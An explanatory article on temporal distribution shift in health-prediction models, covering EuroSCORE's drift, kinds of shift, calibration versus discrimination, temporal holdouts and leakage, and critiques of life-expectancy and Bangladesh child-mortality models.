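# Temporal distribution shift in health-prediction models: how well models trained on past data predict later years

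## How a health prediction goes out of date

A health-prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a person, a hospital or a country to forecast a health outcome, such as a patient's chance of dying after an operation or a country's life expectancy next year. Statisticians fit the model to records from a set period, called the fitting period, and doctors or planners use it in later years. By then the population may have aged, or a new treatment may have arrived. Temporal distribution shift, or temporal shift, means any change after the fitting period in the data or in how the model's inputs relate to the outcome.

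EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, is an example of a model that went out of date. Researchers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients at 128 surgical centres in eight countries, according to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. Later records cover 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland, starting in 2001. That year, 4.1% of patients died in hospital, and EuroSCORE's average predicted risk was 5.6%. By 2011, the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) use these figures in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* to argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

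The average risk predicted by EuroSCORE rose while the actual death rate fell. The formula had not changed, so its predictions rose because the patients' recorded characteristics had changed. Their average age went up, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The link between those characteristics and death must have changed as well, perhaps because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients. In 2012 researchers published a replacement, EuroSCORE II, fitted to 22,381 patients from 43 countries.

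### What can change

Write X for a model's inputs (age, say, or earlier diagnoses) and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs in the population. P(Y|X), which a risk model tries to estimate, is how often the outcome occurs among people with the same inputs.

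Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, P(X), while the risk for any given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose 80% of a population is under 65 and has a 2% yearly risk of an illness, while the other 20% is older and has a 10% risk. The overall rate is 3.6%. If the older share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, but a model that correctly predicted risk from age is still correct for both groups.

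Concept shift, often called "concept drift", is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same inputs now imply a different outcome. In the same example, if a new treatment halves the older group's risk and the mix of ages stays as it was originally, the true rate drops to 2.6% while the model still predicts 3.6%. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which studied patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, lists differing standards of care as a cause, along with unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations. If an unrecorded factor becomes more common, outcomes change even though the model's inputs look the same. A successful model can also cause concept shift. As Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out, if doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, the prediction stops being accurate.

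Label shift is a change in P(Y), meaning that the outcome becomes more or less common overall. It is easiest to understand with the joint distribution split the other way, as P(Y) P(X|Y), as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of education data. Suppose that 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a feverish patient has a 25% chance of having it. If 30% have it during a bad winter, that chance rises to 56%, although pneumonia causes fever as often as before. The education study uses the term only for cases like this, where P(X|Y) stays the same. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines label shift more loosely, as any change in P(Y), so the ageing population and the new treatment above also count.

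Measurement shift is a change in how people record, code or sample data, whether or not the world has changed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on documenting health data, gives the move from paper to electronic records as an example. If the new system prompts doctors to enter diabetes, more patients will carry the diagnosis, many of them with mild cases, and "has diabetes" will imply a lower risk than it did in the data used to fit the model. The model will then overestimate the risk of patients whose health has not changed, so better recording can make its predictions worse.

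The decision to take a measurement is also informative. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) used weekday admissions to train models that predict death in intensive care, then tested the models on weekend admissions, when staff order laboratory tests in a different pattern. Models that ignored the pattern of testing transferred less well to weekend patients. Different kinds of shift often occur together. New diagnosis codes were introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how models built on earlier codes deteriorated from 2020 onwards because the mix of codes and the relations between them had changed.

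### Ranking people and getting the level right

A risk model can fail at discrimination, calibration or both. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to people who go on to have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all pairs of one person who had the event and one who did not, the AUROC is the share in which the person who had the event had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the event.

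Suppose a model gives 2,000 people a risk of 30% and another 8,000 a risk of 5%. It predicts 1,000 events, and 700 happen.

| Group | People | Predicted risk | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 420 | 21% |
| Low risk | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 280 | 3.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 7% |

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E ratio) is 700/1,000, or 0.7. A value below 1 means that the model overestimates risk, here by the same proportion in both groups. The AUROC is 0.72, and it would also have been 0.72, to two decimals, if all 1,000 predicted events had occurred. Multiplying every prediction by 0.7 lowers the expected total to 700 and brings the O:E ratio to 1, but the AUROC doesn't change because the ranking stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*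 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

The level of predicted risk matters because doctors use thresholds to decide whom to treat. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 25%, it will treat all 2,000 people in the upper group, although their real risk is 21%.

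*Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested the original additive EuroSCORE and EuroSCORE II on about 2,300 patients at a Dutch heart centre, 2.4% of whom died. The original score ranked patients well (AUROC 0.840) but overestimated their risk, with an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.48. EuroSCORE II ranked them slightly better (0.871) but underestimated their risk, with a ratio of 1.50. Both ratios use the median predicted risk as the expected value. A few very ill patients usually pull the mean above the median, so using the mean would probably lower both ratios, making the old score's overestimate larger and the new score's underestimate smaller.

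Predictions can also be too spread out, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. The calibration slope measures this. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied a finished model to 152 later patients. The AUROC was high, at 0.88, but the slope was 0.58 and the predicted risks were too high on average. Neither the inputs nor the frequency of the outcome differed significantly from the development data, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem. Fitting the original data too closely also lowers the slope, and with so few patients it is hard to tell this apart from temporal shift.

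Whether a model loses discrimination or calibration depends on what has changed. Discrimination depends on P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among people with and without the event, and calibration depends on P(Y|X), the probability of the event given the inputs. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses this to distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes fever. If only the frequency of the disease changes, the AUROC stays the same but calibration gets worse. In prognosis, the inputs help to cause the outcome, as age affects survival. If the mix of patients changes, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes. The paper's check against published heart disease models found that AUROCs varied more for prognosis, although only 16 of the 1,170 validations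 concerned diagnosis.

The rule assumes that causes keep producing effects in the same way. EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, so its calibration should have held if only the mix of patients had changed. Its calibration did not hold, although its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the decade. This again suggests concept shift or a change in recording.

### Testing on later years

Before a model is used, its developers estimate its accuracy on data they did not use to fit it. They commonly choose these test data at random, setting aside, say, a fifth of the rows and fitting the model to the rest. In a temporal holdout, the test data come only from years after the training period. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a study of infection of the heart's lining, uses a temporal holdout. The researchers fitted their model to patients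 diagnosed from 2008 to 2017 and applied it, without refitting, to those diagnosed from 2018 to 2026.

A model can perform differently on patients from the same period as its training data and on later patients at the same hospital. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* describes a model that predicts cancer patients' uncertainty about their illness. Its AUROC was 0.724 on patients from the same period and 0.663 on later patients.

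Part of the gap between a model's performance on a random split and on later years comes from temporal shift. When the data are tables of countries or regions by year, an error in the random split can also cause part of the gap. Here "fit" marks the rows used for training and "test" marks the rows the researchers hold back.

| Countries and design | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
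| A, random split | fit | fit | test | fit | fit | fit |
| B, random split | fit | fit | fit | fit | test | fit |
| C, random split | test | fit | fit | fit | fit | test |
| A, B and C, temporal holdout | fit | fit | fit | fit | test | test |

Under the random split, the model must predict country A's figure for 2012 after training on A's figures for 2011 and 2013. If life expectancy was 70.3 years in 2011 and 70.9 in 2013, the midpoint of 70.6 will be a very good guess, and finding it takes no knowledge of health. The training data also includes 2012 figures for B and C, so if an epidemic struck all three countries that year, those figures already reflect its effect. A forecaster in 2011 would have no data from 2012 or 2013. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, observe that random splitting turns forecasting into filling in missing values.

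*On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) measures the effect of temporal leakage, the error of letting information from the future into training. The task was to predict which of 3,058 US counties would see income per head fall, using data from 2000 to 2019. A random forest, a common machine-learning method, had an average AUROC of 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without it. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, so leakage made the model look moderately useful when its forecasts were worse than random guessing.

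Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that random splits overstated models' AUROC by an average of only 0.023 on 14 datasets with a genuine time order, and by almost nothing where the data did not really drift. A random split overstates performance most when later years differ from earlier ones, which is when an accurate test would be useful.

Splitting by country, so that all of A's rows go into the test, does not solve the problem, because the other countries' rows still carry the shared trend. That split is better suited to estimating figures for countries that publish none. Even a temporal holdout can leak future information. If a model predicts 2014 deaths from 2014 unemployment, nobody could have run it before 2014 was over. Statistical offices also revise old figures, so the 2010 value in today's table may not be the one a forecaster had at the time. Cerqua and colleagues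 therefore recommend inputs at least a year older than the outcome. *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (2026) follows their principles, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. It uses several time windows to account for the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

Splitting data at random can be reasonable when choosing among versions of a model, as long as the final test uses only later data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept their final test set strictly later and compared ways of dividing the earlier data to make this choice. A random division often beat holding back the newest of the earlier data, largely because the model could then train on the data closest to the period it had to predict.

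A single holdout also tests a model on only one stretch of years, which may be unusually stable or unstable. A rolling-origin test repeats the holdout with later cut-offs, for example by fitting the model on 2000 to 2010 to predict 2011, then on 2000 to 2011 to predict 2012. The fitting period can grow at each step or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest year. Either way, the test gives an error for each cut-off.

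Those errors need a baseline for comparison. The simplest is the persistence forecast, which predicts that next year's value will equal the last one observed. Hewamalage and colleagues note that no method can do better on average when each value in a series is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. National health figures often change little from one year to the next, so a model's error can look tiny and still be larger than that of the persistence forecast.

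Some shifts are gradual, like a slow rise in life expectancy as care improves, and others are sudden, like the fall in deaths from an infectious disease after a vaccine campaign. A rolling-origin test exposes gradual change well because errors tend to grow with distance from the fitting period. A sudden shift causes large errors in one year, which an average over all cut-offs can hide. A persistence forecast is also wrong that year, but it starts from the new level the next year, while a model that relies on many years of past data may carry the old trend forward for years.

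Testing a model on past data cannot show how well it will predict after an event unlike any in that data. A model trained on 2000–2014 could predict 2015–2019 well and then fail in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and no other split of the earlier years would have revealed the problem. For this reason, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call a single validation "only a snapshot" and advise hospitals to keep monitoring a model while it is in use.

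Researchers who test models on past years already know the outcomes. If they try several models on the same holdout and report the best, they have used the holdout to select the model. In Roth's experiments, this kind of selection raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average. Publishing a forecast before the outcome occurs prevents this, but it may take years to check the forecast.

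## Life-expectancy models fitted to 2000–2015 data

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if one year's death rates applied throughout their life. Many machine-learning models that predict it are trained on one public table from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The table combines figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations for 193 countries from 2000 to 2015. It has 22 columns, including adult mortality, vaccination coverage and national income per head, and each row covers one country in one year. It contains 2,938 of the 3,088 rows needed to cover every country in every year.

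### Three models and their scores

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Life Expectancy Prediction* (Dolgopolyi, Amaslidou and Margaritou, 2025) compared three methods on this table. Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree splits the rows into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether adult mortality is above a certain level, and predicts each row's life expectancy as the average of its group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, in this case 200.

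Cleaning removed two thirds of the table's rows. The researchers first dropped seven columns in which more than 5% of the values were missing, including national income, population and schooling. Removing the rows that still had gaps left 2,888. They then removed rows with impossible or inconsistent values, for example by capping average body mass index at 100 and comparing infant deaths with deaths under five. This left 941 rows, disproportionately from the later years. The researchers do not report how many rows each check removed. *A machine learning based prediction model for life expectancy* (Omondi, Lipesa and colleagues, 2022) kept 2,832 rows of the same table, which shows that cleaning it is partly a matter of judgement.

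Dolgopolyi and colleagues replaced each country's name with its latitude and longitude, trained the models on 70% of the rows and tested them on the other 30%, about 280 rows. They mention no cut-off year. They used scikit-learn, which shuffles rows by default when splitting a table, so the split was almost certainly random.

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error (years) | RMSE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
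| Linear regression | 0.7296 | 3.74 | 4.82 |
| Decision tree | 0.8979 | 2.09 | 2.96 |
| Random forest | 0.9423 | 1.48 | 2.22 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors. The RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. R² compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the overall average for every row. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0.

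The paper presents its analysis as forecasting for health planners, but warns that data from 2000–2015 may not reflect new pandemics or changed social and economic conditions. It advises readers to interpret the analysis "with caution when extrapolating to current contexts". The warning is sound, but the scores would be weak evidence about later years even without a pandemic.

### Countries the model has already seen

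A country's coordinates identify it as surely as its name does. The 941 rows come from at most 193 countries, an average of at least 4.9 rows each. If a country has five rows and one is in the test set, each of the other four had a 70% chance of going into the training set, so the chance that none of them did is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The model has therefore nearly always trained on the same country in other years, some of them later than the year it has to predict.

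It is uncertain how much the forest used this. Longitude appears near the top of the single decision tree, although it has no direct effect on health. But every group in that tree had to contain at least five training rows, more than many countries had, so the tree would often have pooled a country with its neighbours. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar life expectancies, so a pooled average may still be a good guess. Only a temporal holdout would have measured how well the model predicts later years. NEXUS-LE, a newer model described below, was tested with both a random split and a temporal holdout.

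### Inputs that already contain the answer

Adult mortality in this table is the number of people per 1,000 who would die between the ages of 15 and 60. Deaths under five are another input. Both are closely related to the outcome, because WHO derives life expectancy from life tables, which Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth* describes as built on death rates for each age and sex.

A simplified life table shows how close the relation is. Start with 100,000 newborns. Suppose that 5,000 die before the age of five, at an average age of one, and that nobody dies between five and 15. Adult mortality is 200 per 1,000, so 19,000 of the remaining 95,000 die between 15 and 60, at an average age of 42. The other 76,000 live to 78 on average. Life expectancy is the total number of years lived divided by the number of newborns:

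(5,000 × 1 + 19,000 × 42 + 76,000 × 78) / 100,000 = 67.3 years

If adult mortality falls to 150 per 1,000 and nothing else changes, the calculated life expectancy rises to 69.0 years. A model given child and adult mortality only has to learn how long people live after 60, which varies much less between countries than the chance of reaching 60.

Using adult mortality to predict life expectancy is harmless if the aim is to fill a gap in an old table. But a forecaster in 2015 who wanted life expectancy for 2020 would first have had to predict the model's inputs for that year, including adult mortality, which WHO would later derive from the same death rates as life expectancy. Errors in those predictions would have added to the model's own. Demographers usually forecast death rates at each age and calculate life expectancy from them.

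Adult mortality had less influence in the random forest than in the other two models. The forest's most important inputs were diphtheria vaccination, the year and measles cases. A forecaster in 2015 also could not have known vaccination coverage or measles cases for 2020, only the year.

### Trees and straight lines after 2015

A decision tree can split its training rows by year, for example at 2010, but it cannot learn a split beyond 2015 because no training row is later than that. Every later year therefore falls on the same side of every split as 2015, and if the other inputs stay the same, the prediction for 2040 is identical to the one for 2015. The same is true of an average of 200 trees. Linear regression instead changes the prediction by a fixed amount for each additional year, including years after 2015.

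Suppose a country's life expectancy rises by 0.3 years annually, from 70.0 in 2000 to 74.5 in 2015, and the tree's last group covers 2011 to 2015.

| Year | If the trend continues | Linear regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 2015 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| 2020 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
| 2030 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 73.9 |

Changes in the other inputs can still affect a tree's prediction. But each prediction is an average of outcomes in the training data, so the forest can never predict a life expectancy above the highest one it was trained on. The countries with the highest life expectancy regularly set new records, which the forest could not have predicted.

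The linear model's advantage in the example depends on the trend continuing. When life expectancy falls, a flat prediction can be closer to the truth than a rising one. A random split of 2000–2015 does not test how either model predicts later years, because all the test years lie within the range of the training years. Fitting the models to 2000–2010 and testing them on 2011–2015 would have shown the forest's predictions levelling off, using only the researchers' own data.

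### R² and the persistence forecast

An R² of 0.94 sounds impressive mainly because countries differ so much. R² and RMSE are linked through the standard deviation (SD) of the outcomes in the test set, a measure of how widely they are spread:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / SD)²

For the forest, this gives an SD of 2.2245 / √(1 − 0.9423), or about 9.3 years. The other two models' scores give the same SD, as expected if all three used the same test rows.

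Life expectancy varies so widely that the overall average is a very poor guess for most countries and is easy to beat. The persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is harder to beat. If its RMSE were half a year, its R² would be 1 − (0.5/9.3)², or about 0.997. With an RMSE of a full year, its R² would still be about 0.988.

Half a year is a generous allowance for ordinary times. *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024), published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the pandemic cut global life expectancy by 1.8 years, back to its 2012 level. The world had therefore gained about 0.26 years of life expectancy a year between 2012 and 2019. For a country improving at that pace, a figure almost six years old would be about as accurate as the forest, whose average error was 1.48 years. Life expectancy in individual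 countries can change much faster, such as during a war or an epidemic, so a comparison using national figures would be less one-sided, but Dolgopolyi and colleagues did not make one.

### What happened after 2015

WHO's latest estimates, published on 2 October 2026, run to 2023. Global life expectancy fell from 73.4 years in 2019 to 71.5 in 2021, then recovered to 73.3 in 2023. The 2019 and 2023 figures are from Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), and the 2021 figure is from Naharnet's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026). WHO attributes 9.4 million deaths directly to COVID-19 in 2021 and 900,000 in 2023.

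A model that extended the earlier trend, a gain of 0.26 years annually, beyond 2019 would have been about 2.4 years too high in 2021 and 1.1 too high in 2023. Global life expectancy fell by 1.9 years between 2019 and 2021 and rose by 1.8 between 2021 and 2023, so a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous year's figure, would have missed by an average of a little under one year. That is less than the forest's average error on countries in 2000–2015, although a global average varies less from year to year than the figures for single countries.

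UN News' *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024) reports that life expectancy fell by around three years in the Americas and South-East Asia but only slightly in the Western Pacific. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that women's life expectancy had fully recovered worldwide by 2023, while the Americas, parts of Europe and many richer countries had not returned to their earlier levels. Because both the fall and the recovery were uneven, no single correction to a model's output, such as subtracting 1.9 years from every prediction for 2021, would have fixed its errors.

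For a model fitted to the 2000–2015 table, the pandemic was also a concept shift. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, and the table's adult mortality column stops at age 60. Two years with the same adult mortality, child deaths and vaccination coverage could therefore have very different life expectancies, depending on how many people over 60 the virus killed.

Slower changes also affect the model. Noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer caused 58% of deaths in 2000 and 74% in 2023. HIV/AIDS fell from the seventh leading cause of death to the 22nd over the same period. The table's several columns on infections or vaccination probably explain less of the difference in life expectancy between countries now than they did in 2000.

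### Past figures also change

A model's training data can go out of date even for the years they cover, because estimates for past years can be revised. In May 2024, WHO put global life expectancy at 71.4 years in 2021, down 1.8 years from 2019, which implies about 73.2 years in 2019. The October 2026 edition gives 71.5 years for 2021 and 73.4 for 2019. The revision for 2019, about 0.2 years, is most of the gain in a normal year.

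Life-expectancy estimates change partly because much of the world does not register all deaths. Of an estimated 61 million deaths in 2023, countries reported only about 21 million to WHO with information on the cause. Where records are incomplete, statisticians estimate mortality from surveys and models, and they may revise estimates for earlier years when new evidence appears. A life-expectancy model trained on these estimates partly learns the statisticians' methods.

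Other organisations publish their own life-expectancy series, and the differences between them are larger than WHO's revisions. HumanProgress' *Life expectancy is returning to pre-pandemic levels* quotes the United Nations figures, and Euronews' *Global life expectancy returns to pre-pandemic levels but major health challenges remain* (2025) gives those of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness worldwide.

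| Series (global life expectancy, years) | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, May 2024 | about 73.2 | 71.4 | – | – |
| WHO, October 2026 | 73.4 | 71.5 | – | 73.3 |
| United Nations | 72.6 | – | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Global Burden of Disease | – | 71.7 | – | 73.8 |

The WHO and United Nations estimates of life expectancy for 2019 differ by 0.8 years, about as much as life expectancy normally rises in three years. Because of this measurement shift, a model trained on one series and tested on the other would appear to have a sizeable error even if its predictions were perfect.

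The Kaggle table is a static copy and had faults from the start. The compiler of OpenML's *WHO-national-life-expectancy* (2022) called the information in an existing Kaggle table on the subject "corrupted" and built a replacement from WHO and UNESCO data, covering 183 countries from 2000 to 2016. Another replacement, Baselight's *Life Expectancy (WHO) Fixed*, covers 179 countries. Despite its name, it takes the outcome column, life expectancy, from the World Bank rather than WHO, along with national income and population. Scores from models trained on these tables are not strictly comparable, even though the tables have similar columns and cover almost the same years.

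### A newer model with a test on later years

*A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* (Chinthaginjala, Tera and colleagues, August 2026) introduced NEXUS-LE, a model fitted to data for 2000–2021. It uses further models to combine the predictions of three tree-based models, and a final model to correct some of the remaining error. Its test R² was 0.9878, with an RMSE of 1.07 years and a mean absolute error of 0.62 years. The extra stages contributed little, as a single tree-based model had a slightly lower RMSE (1.05 years), though a slightly higher mean absolute error.

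The researchers divided their rows at random, with 70% for training, 15% for testing and 15% for setting the width of the prediction intervals. They removed the year column "to prevent temporal leakage", but the neighbouring years of a test row could still be in the training set. They also replaced each country's name with the average life expectancy in its other rows. According to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, this was the most influential input. It moved predictions by an average of 4.96 years, compared with 0.93 years for the next input, a death rate.

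Chinthaginjala and colleagues defend the high score by noting that earlier teams reached R² values of 0.9504 and 0.9729 on similar data, and they conclude that high values are a characteristic of the dataset. They are probably right, because countries differ widely and change slowly, so any method that can identify a country will score well. For the same reason, a high R² is poor evidence that a model can forecast.

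NEXUS-LE has 22,050 rows, which the researchers call country-year observations, but 193 countries over 22 years make only 4,246. Sex is one of the inputs, so the table may have separate rows for men, women and both together, but that would bring the total to only 12,738. The rows also cannot be spread evenly over the countries or the years, because 22,050 is not a multiple of 193 or 22. The data came from a Kaggle notebook that merged several tables, and the paper does not explain the extra rows.

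The paper's figures for missing values are also inconsistent. It reports that 9.8% of values are missing, which would be about 324,000 of the 3.3 million cells in a table of 22,050 rows and 150 columns. But it also reports filling in 2,159,510 missing entries, about 65% of the cells. Tables with different columns may have been stacked on top of one another, which would produce both extra rows and many gaps.

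The extra rows matter because the split was random. There are about five rows per country and year on average. If there were exactly five for each, the arithmetic used above for coordinates implies that more than 99% of test rows would have at least one row from the same country and year in the training set. Some of these may be exact copies. The model could then look up the answer instead of predicting it, and nobody can tell how much of the 0.9878 comes from this without the deduplicated table.

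Chinthaginjala and colleagues recognised that a random split is not enough for data of this kind and ran further tests. In one, a temporal holdout, they trained NEXUS-LE on data from 2000–2018 and tested it on data from 2019–2021, which include the first two years of the pandemic.

| Test | R² | RMSE (years) | Mean absolute error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 15% of rows, 2000–2021 | 0.9878 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
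| Trained on 2000–2018, tested on 2019–2021 | 0.958 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

The average error rose by half, a modest loss for a period with such a large shock. The researchers take this as evidence that the model is stable even in a global health emergency, but the model did not have to foresee the pandemic because it received the inputs for 2019, 2020 and 2021, including death rates. Nobody could have made these predictions in 2018, before those data existed.

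The paper does not compare NEXUS-LE with a persistence forecast, which would repeat each country's 2018 life expectancy for 2019–2021, but that forecast's error can be roughly estimated by assuming that every country followed the global average. Given normal progress, the 2018 average would have been about 73.1 years, which is 0.3 too low for 2019 and 1.6 too high for 2021. If the 2020 figure lay between the 2019 peak and the 2021 low, the RMSE over the three years would be between 0.9 and 1.3 years. Real countries diverged from the average, so the true RMSE would be higher, and it could be above or below NEXUS-LE's 1.39. A model given each year's death rates should easily beat a persistence forecast, but these results do not show that NEXUS-LE did.

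Two other tests measured performance across regions and data sources more than over time. When the researchers withheld one WHO region at a time, the RMSE ranged from 1.09 to 1.41 years, but the training data still included the test years for the rest of the world. A test on World Bank data, which again covered 2000–2021, gave an RMSE of 1.51 years. Most of its 189 countries must also have been in the training data.

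### Prediction intervals and exchangeable rows

NEXUS-LE also gives a range around each prediction, using split-conformal prediction. This method sets the width of the ranges from the trained model's errors on rows it was not trained on.

1. Fit the model to the training rows.
2. Predict the 3,308 calibration rows, the 15% set aside for this purpose, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 3,144, which is 95% of 3,309, rounded up. For NEXUS-LE this error was 2.59 years.
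4. For a new row, give the model's prediction plus or minus 2.59 years.

The reasoning holds for any distribution of errors, provided the new row is exchangeable with the calibration rows, meaning that shuffling all the rows together would not change their statistical behaviour. The new row's error is then equally likely to take any of the 3,309 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls at or below position 3,144 is 3,144/3,309, or about 95%.

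On the random test rows, 95.04% of the true values fell inside the intervals. Chinthaginjala and colleagues regard this as confirmation that exchangeability holds for their data. It holds because they drew the calibration and test rows at random from the same table. Any model would have come close to 95% coverage with this split, though a very bad one would have had wider intervals. The result doesn't show that the intervals would reach 95% coverage in 2027, because data from that year would not be a random draw from a table that ends in 2021.

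The 95% coverage guarantee is also an average over all rows, so the intervals could cover every year in a stable country and miss most years in a country at war. The researchers divided countries into four income groups and found coverage between 94.8% and 95.3% in each, but this does not show whether coverage holds over time. They do not report coverage for 2019–2021.

Their other figures allow an estimate of the intervals' coverage on those years. The mean absolute error was 1.52 times the error on random rows. If every error grew by that factor, an interval of ±2.59 years would contain only the errors that were below 1.70 years on the random rows. The 90% interval for the random rows was ±1.66 years, so the intervals labelled 95% would miss the true value for a little under 10% of countries instead of 5%.

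The intervals are also wide relative to the changes that planners want to predict. A range of 2.59 years on either side of the 2019 global figure would have included the pandemic low of 71.5. Calibrating the intervals on recent years would be more realistic. Researchers could fit the model to 2000–2015 data and set the width from its errors on 2016–2018. This would account for slow drift after the training period, but the 2016–2018 data include no error like the one in 2020.

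## Child deaths in Bangladesh's national surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have run in over 90 lower- and middle-income countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. Interviewers visit a national sample of homes and ask women about the children they have had, including those who died. Each round reaches different families, whereas a table of national statistics lists the same countries every year. Researchers can therefore fit a model to a country's early rounds and test it on new people in a later one.

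In *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026) tested how well models trained on past data from Bangladesh predicted which children in later years had died before the age of five.

| Survey round | Births | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7,601 | 348 | 4.6% |
| 2014 | 6,779 | 266 | 3.9% |
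| 2017 | 8,044 | 321 | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 11,538 | 355 | 3.1% |
| All | 33,962 | 1,290 | 3.8% |

The 26 inputs describe the mother (her age and schooling, for example), the household (wealth, region), the birth (birth order, time since the previous birth, size at birth) and the care she received. The researchers compared three kinds of model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third was a small neural network with one layer of 32 units.

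### Four ways to test the same models

Fahim and colleagues kept the inputs and model types fixed and changed only the choice of births for fitting and testing.

| Design | Fitted to | Tested on | AUROC of the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled random split | 27,169 births from all rounds | 6,793 other births from all rounds | 0.775 |
| Pooled random split, smaller fitting set | 14,380 births from all rounds | the same 6,793 births | 0.768 |
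| Random split within 2022 | 9,230 births from 2022 | 2,308 other births from 2022 | 0.669 |
| Temporal holdout | 14,380 births from 2011 and 2014 | all 11,538 births from 2022 | 0.730 |

The smaller pooled design uses as many births for fitting as the temporal holdout, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between their scores.

In the temporal design, the researchers used the 2017 round to choose the network's structure and to recalibrate the finished models, and kept it out of both fitting and the final test. They chose the structure with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes random changes. It ran for 15 generations of 25 candidate networks and scored each network by its AUROC on the 2017 births. Both steps required births that were new to the models. Scoring candidates on births they had already learned from, for example, would have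 favoured networks that memorise those births. Because 2017 was kept out of fitting, the newest births in the fitting data came from a survey eight years older than the test survey. Adding 2017 to the fitting data raised the AUROC only marginally.

The neural network's AUROC varied by 0.106 across the test designs, while the three model types differed by at most 0.015 within any one design. An unsuitable test could therefore misstate a model's performance by more than a team would gain from choosing between a neural network and logistic regression.

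### How many children to follow up

Suppose a health programme can follow up only the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk. Fahim and colleagues use "number needed to screen" to mean the number of children followed up for each death among them.

| Design | Deaths in test set | Children followed up | Deaths found | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled random split | 258 | 679 | 122 | 5.6 |
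| Temporal holdout | 355 | 1,154 | 152 | 7.6 |
| Random split within 2022 | 71 | 231 | 21 | 11.0 |

Picking children at random in 2022 would have meant following up about 32 for each death found, so even the worst of these results is useful. But the three designs lead to very different plans. A programme able to follow up 1,154 children would expect to find about 207 deaths based on the pooled split and 105 based on the split within 2022. The number in the temporal holdout was 152.

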